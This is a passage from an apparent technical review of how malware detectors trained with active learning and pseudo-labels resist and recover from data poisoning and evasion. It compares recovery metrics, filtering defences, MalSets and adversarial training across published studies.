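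The researchers began with labels for 20% of the early data and tested budgets of 50 to 250 labels a month. They computed AUT from the area under the precision–recall curve, so their scores are not comparable with DRMD's. The table gives the scores for malware in later months at a budget of 100 labels a month. The last column shows the scores for Chen and colleagues' method using the same partly labelled early data.

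| Collection | SEED | Chen and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| BODMAS (Windows) | 0.810 | 0.613 |
| AndroZoo (Android) | 0.855 | 0.780 |
| APIGraph (Android) | 0.930 | 0.948 |

More labels did not reliably raise SEED's score. On the Windows programs, it scored 0.793 with 50 labels a month, 0.810 with 100, 0.782 with 150 and 0.777 with 200. These differences are within the variation between runs. On AndroZoo, a conventional method that received every label scored 0.938, so using few labels still lowered performance there.

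Amalapuram and colleagues also address wrong labels, each of which can affect many updates because SEED repeatedly trains on stored examples. They propose waiting one, three or eleven months before storing a new example, in the hope that its label will have settled by then. The delay would not stop clean-label poisoning.

#### More training data, with less of it checked

Pseudo-labels let the model learn from more of the stream without a person reviewing any more of it. In the earlier example with 10,000 arrivals, the better query strategy found 8 of the 50 poisoned inputs. If the system discards every input that analysts did not label, the other 42 have no effect on training. Suppose it instead adds 8,000 of the model's confident verdicts as pseudo-labels, including 30 of the 42 that are malware the model calls benign. The training set then gains 30 of the attacker's files with the wrong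 label and 8 with the right one, and analysts have checked only 1% of the new examples.

None of the three pseudo-label papers reports a test against a poisoning attack. Alam and colleagues warn that poisoning could make pseudo-labelling reinforce its own errors, but they leave defences to future work. Haque and colleagues recognise that clean-label poisoning could target CITADEL and argue that using several selection criteria reduces the risk. Amalapuram and colleagues assume an attacker who does not know the training data or the algorithm and does not try to influence training.

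Checking twenty random pseudo-labels a day would reveal within a month if several per cent of them were wrong. But if 30 of a day's 8,000 pseudo-labelled files are poisoned, twenty checks have only a 7% chance of finding even one.

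## How well detectors recover after poisoning

Some poison will get past any practical amount of review, so it matters whether later labels can repair a detector that has already learned from it. Two studies of Android malware test this most directly. McFadden, Kan and colleagues (2023), in *RPAL*, trained detectors on data with flipped labels, then updated them for two years with new labels chosen by uncertainty sampling. McFadden, Kan and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Active Learning on Availability Data Poisoning*, ran the test for four years on three types of classifier. They call this kind of repair passive recovery because it is a by-product of active learning, which operators use to keep up with drift.

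### Measuring recovery

Both studies compare a poisoned detector with one that trained on correct labels and gets new labels at the same rate. They use three terms:

- The tolerance margin is how far the poisoned detector's F1 score can fall below the other detector's and still count as recovered.
- The intercept is the first month in which the score is within this margin.
- The recovery rate is the share of months, counting from the intercept, in which the score is within the margin.

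The scores below are invented to show how the measures work.

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Poisoned | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Gap | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

With a margin of 0.05, the intercept is month 4. The gap is within the margin in four of the five months from then on, so the recovery rate is 80%. With a margin of 0.03, the intercept moves to month 6 but the recovery rate rises to 100%, so a high recovery rate can go with a late recovery.

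The score needed to count as recovered also changes over time. In this example, drift lowers the never-poisoned detector's score from 0.80 to 0.73, so the poisoned detector counts as recovered at a score well below the clean detector's in the first month.

### Two years of updates

The 2023 study used 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, a tenth of them malicious. The researchers flipped 2%, 4%, 8% or 16% of the labels in the 2014 training data while keeping the share of malware the same. In each of the next 24 months, the detector received correct labels for the 2% to 16% of new apps it was least certain about.

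The test used two descriptions of each app. The Drebin set lists individual features such as permissions and function calls, while MaMaDroid summarises the order in which an app calls groups of functions. The table gives the intercept in months, with the recovery rate in brackets, for a margin of 0.02.

| Features | New apps labelled | 2% poisoned | 4% poisoned | 8% poisoned | 16% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
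| Drebin | 2% | 9 (62%) | 16 (44%) | 21 (50%) | Never |
| | 4% | 8 (82%) | 12 (62%) | 19 (33%) | Never |
| | 8% | 7 (78%) | 8 (71%) | 14 (64%) | Never |
| | 16% | 4 (86%) | 10 (80%) | 14 (82%) | 19 (67%) |
| MaMaDroid | 2% | 9 (75%) | 11 (64%) | 19 (83%) | 21 (75%) |
| | 4% | 9 (88%) | 11 (64%) | 11 (71%) | 22 (67%) |
| | 8% | 2 (74%) | 7 (50%) | 14 (64%) | 24 (100%) |
| | 16% | 3 (73%) | 12 (85%) | 16 (89%) | 21 (75%) |

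With Drebin features, the average intercept rose from 7 months at 2% poisoning to 17 months at 8%. At 16%, the detector recovered within two years only at the highest labelling rate. Extra labels did not fully make up for extra poison. When the labelling rate equalled the poisoning rate, recovery took 9 months at 2% poisoning with either feature set, but 19 months at 16% with Drebin and 21 with MaMaDroid.

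Extra labels also had an uneven effect. With MaMaDroid features and 8% poisoning, recovery took 19 months at the lowest labelling rate, 11 at the next and 16 at the highest. Some of the recovery rates are based on very few months. The 100% in the table is for a detector that first came within the margin in month 24, the last month of the test, so it covers a single month.

MaMaDroid had an earlier or equal intercept and a higher recovery rate than the Drebin detectors in 8 of the 16 settings, and the other 8 were mixed or tied. But the Drebin detectors had the higher F1 score 96.5% of the time. Recovery is measured against the same detector without poisoning, so a weaker detector has a lower score to get back to. An operator who chose a detector by its recovery figures could therefore choose the one with the lower F1 score.

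### Four years and three classifiers

The 2024 study used about 259,000 apps from 2014 to 2018, again with 2014 for training. Three of its yearly totals add up to almost exactly the size of the earlier dataset, so the 2024 dataset appears to be the same collection with two more years added. About 4,300 apps arrived in an average month, so labelling 2% to 16% of them required roughly 90 to 690 labels a month.

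The researchers tested a linear support vector machine, a random forest and a neural network on Drebin features. With a margin of 0.05, recovery took nine months on average and the recovery rate was 70%. The three classifiers' rates ranged from 65% to 73%. More poison delayed recovery even when the detector received many labels.

With stricter margins, the average recovery rate fell to 53% at 0.01 and 42% at zero. At a margin of zero, the poisoned detector has to match or beat the clean one. Even an equally good detector would be ahead in only about half the months by chance, so the 42% is less discouraging than it seems.

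McFadden and colleagues found that the recovery rate depended more on the amounts of poison and labelling than on the type of classifier. They also report that models with greater capacity, which can learn more complex patterns, recovered and performed better overall.

### Repair without prevention

In these tests, all the poison was in the initial training data. Every later label was correct, and the attacker neither sent more poison nor reacted to the updates. The results therefore measure how well correct labels repair an already poisoned detector. They don't show whether uncertainty sampling would catch poison as it arrived, or whether a detector could recover while an attack continued.

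Nine months is also a long time to leave a damaged detector in service. An operator who knew which labels were wrong could correct them and retrain immediately, so passive recovery is mainly useful when nobody has noticed the attack.

Suppose the initial training set has 50,000 apps, 8% of them with flipped labels, and analysts label 4% of the 4,300 apps that arrive each month. After nine months, they have added about 1,550 correct labels. If nobody has removed the 4,000 wrong ones, those still make up 7.8% of the set. Since the new labels hardly dilute the poison, they probably help the detector recover because they describe recent apps, which are also the ones in the monthly tests. Malware that resembles the mislabelled apps from 2014 might still get through.

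The measures are also unsuited to targeted attacks because they depend on the overall F1 score. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) tested a logistic regression detector with poison making up 15% of its training data. The detector missed more than 80% of the malware that the attacker had chosen, but its other verdicts changed little. A detector with such a small blind spot could be within the tolerance margin from the first month and count as recovered while it still missed the attacker's malware.

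Targeted attacks may also need far less poisoned data than the 2% to 16% used in the recovery tests. Lan and colleagues found that poisoning 1% of the training data could make Android detectors unusable. They also found that 0.015%, or seven or eight apps in a set of 50,000, was enough to make a detector misjudge chosen harmless apps.

### Filtering training data without an analyst

Automatic filters try to remove poison before the model trains on it. An early one, developed for spam filters, measures how each training example changes the spam filter's performance and discards those that make it worse. Because it ignores whether the label is correct, it can in principle catch clean-label poison too. But in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (2018), Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues point out that it has to retrain the model for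 every example it checks, or 50,000 times for a set of 50,000. They also warn that it can be unreliable when there are few examples and many features. A later technique estimates each example's influence without retraining, so that a person can inspect the most influential ones.

Paudice and colleagues proposed a filter that needs less computation and removes outliers before training. It worked well for linear classifiers against poison optimised to do as much damage as possible, because the attack methods of the time did not limit how unusual the poisoned examples could look, and most of these examples were far from the genuine data. Flipped labels were much harder to detect, because the examples were ordinary and only their labels were wrong. Later in 2018, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang showed in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* that attacks designed to evade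 filters could get past many common ones.

In *Defending against Poisoning Attacks in Online Learning Settings* (2019), Collinge, Lupu and Muñoz-González tested two defences for models that update continuously. The first skips any training example whose given label has a probability below a threshold β under the current model.

In a test on handwritten digits, poison made up 10% of the incoming data. The attack raised the error rate in telling sixes from nines from 12% to 25%, but the filter with β = 0.1 prevented the rise completely. Collinge and colleagues note that a higher threshold blocks more poison but also makes it harder for the model to adapt to natural drift.

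This filter would conflict with human review. Suppose a detector gives a new kind of malware a 3% probability of being malicious, and an analyst correctly labels it as malware. With β = 0.1, the system would discard the label, although corrections of confident mistakes are the most valuable ones an analyst can make. An operator would have to exempt analysts' labels from the filter.

The second defence combines a model that learns quickly with one that learns slowly. The output is

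λ × (fast model's output) + (1 − λ) × (slow model's output)

where λ can vary between 0.08 and 0.92. The system keeps adjusting λ to whatever works best on a separate set of 200 correctly labelled images. In normal use, the fast model dominated, with λ at 0.92. During an attack in which 17% of the data was poisoned, λ fell gradually to 0.08 and the slow model took over. Once the fast model had recovered, λ went back up.

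This limits the damage from a short attack, but a slow model protects less well against a patient attacker, and on drifting data it may be out of date by the time it is needed. The defence also requires human labour in a security setting, because somebody has to label the 200 test examples correctly and replace them as malware changes.

#### Newer filters and repairs

More recent filters have had mixed results on security data. Severi and colleagues' 2024 filter, which removes suspicious groups of benign examples, stopped most clean-label backdoor attacks on Windows malware and botnet detectors. But Lan and colleagues found that anomaly detection on the training data did not stop their targeted attack on Android detectors.

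Other researchers try to repair the model after an attack. *PDLRecover* (2025) uses machine unlearning, which removes the effect of particular training data from a trained model. It is designed for decentralised learning, in which many participants train a model together without pooling their data. In the earlier methods it builds on, a central server stores the shared model and every participant's updates from each round of training. After an attack, the server uses this history to estimate how the model would have developed without the poison. This could be much quicker than waiting for new labels, but somebody first has to identify the poison or the participant who supplied it.

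None of these filtering experiments compares automatic filtering with analysts' labels on the same poisoned detector. McFadden and colleagues list the relationship between active learning and other poisoning defences as an open research question. Automatic filtering and analyst labelling could work well together, since outlier filters tend to miss flipped labels that an analyst could correct. Researchers have tested automatic filters in spam and network traffic detection, but there seems to be no equivalent of the Android recovery test for either.

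### Updating a detector while attacks continue

In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) tested something closer to a continuing attack. They trained detectors on Android apps from 2021 and updated them every month until the end of 2024. Each month, most of the detectors received labels for the 400 apps they were least certain about, or about 9% of that month's new apps. From January 2022, a simulated attacker added harmless-looking code to every malicious app until the detector classified it as harmless.

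These altered apps replaced the originals in the stream, so some of them entered the training data. The simulated analyst always labelled them correctly as malware, so the attack was a form of evasion. The experiment shows how well a detector can learn from the attacker's files once someone has labelled them.

In the table, evasion is the share of malware that the attacker got past the detector, counting only malware it would otherwise have detected. The third column comes from a comparison in which the attacker tested altered apps against each month's detector, but the detector was updated with only unaltered apps.

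| Detector | F1 without attack | Evasion, updated on unaltered apps | Evasion, updated on altered apps | F1, updated on altered apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.305 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Random forest | 0.383 | 100% | 80% | 0.075 |
| Chen and colleagues' hierarchical encoder | 0.381 | 100% | 83% | 0.072 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.375 | 100% | 55% | 0.174 |
| DRMD | 0.436 | 100% | 26% | 0.323 |
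| MalSets | 0.384 | 0% | 0% | 0.384 |

Labels for altered apps greatly helped some detectors but did not help others. DRMD regained about three-quarters of its normal F1 score, while the linear model detected essentially no malware. In the label-flipping tests, by contrast, the type of classifier had little effect on the recovery rate. One likely reason is that the attacker who altered apps responded to every update, so a detector had to learn something the attacker could not easily work around.

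The scores were modest even without an attack. In the dataset, an app counts as malicious if as few as two antivirus engines flag it. That label covers many borderline cases, so the scores are not comparable with those in the label-flipping tests.

Herzog and colleagues designed MalSets so that adding code to an app can never lower its malware score. The detector converts every feature *s* of an app into a list of numbers φ₁(*s*), φ₂(*s*) and so on. For each position *j* in the list, it keeps the highest value found among the app's features, and the score is

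*b* + Σⱼ *w*ⱼ maxₛ φⱼ(*s*), with every *w*ⱼ ≥ 0

An extra feature can raise one of these maximums but cannot reduce it, and no weight is negative, so adding features cannot lower the score. The drawback is that harmless features no longer count in an app's favour. A version without the restriction on the weights had an F1 score of 0.481 when there was no attack.

This guarantee covers only evasion by adding content. Herzog and colleagues warn that MalSets can still be poisoned, for instance by an attacker who adds malicious features to benign apps. Training on those apps as benign could teach the detector to ignore the same features in malware.

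### Adapting to drift and resisting evasion

A detector may still be easy to evade after active learning restores its accuracy. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) studied Android detectors that had been through adversarial training, which means training on malware altered to evade them. Ordinary active learning restored the accuracy they had lost to drift but weakened their resistance to evasion. The researchers preserved both accuracy and resistance by generating new altered samples from each period's malware and adding them to the update. An operator who tracks only the F1 score after each update would not notice the loss of resistance.

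*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) found a similar gap in AdvDA, a Windows malware detector designed to adapt to drift with few labels. Each month, AdvDA trains on older labelled programs and 500 randomly chosen recent ones, and learns to represent both groups the same way. Over five monthly updates, it detected an average of 70% of unaltered malware.

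Li and colleagues then tried two kinds of evasion on malware that the detector had caught. An attacker with full access to the model succeeded every time by changing the detector's numerical inputs directly. An attacker who could only alter working programs and see the resulting scores succeeded 13% of the time. The second figure is a better guide to practical risk, because changed numerical inputs may not correspond to any working program.

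Adversarial training reduced the attacks' success rates to about 3% for small changes to the inputs and 5% for altered programs. But each defence worked only against the kind of attack used in its training. Detectors trained on altered programs still failed every time against direct changes to their inputs, and those trained on altered inputs were no more reliable against altered programs than the original detector. When the researchers also added altered versions of the older malware to the training data, the success rate for altered programs fell only from 5% to 3%, while detection of ordinary malware dropped from 70% to 31%.

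These experiments tested evasion and did not poison the training data. They still matter for recovery, because malware that evades a repaired detector can enter its next training set labelled as benign.
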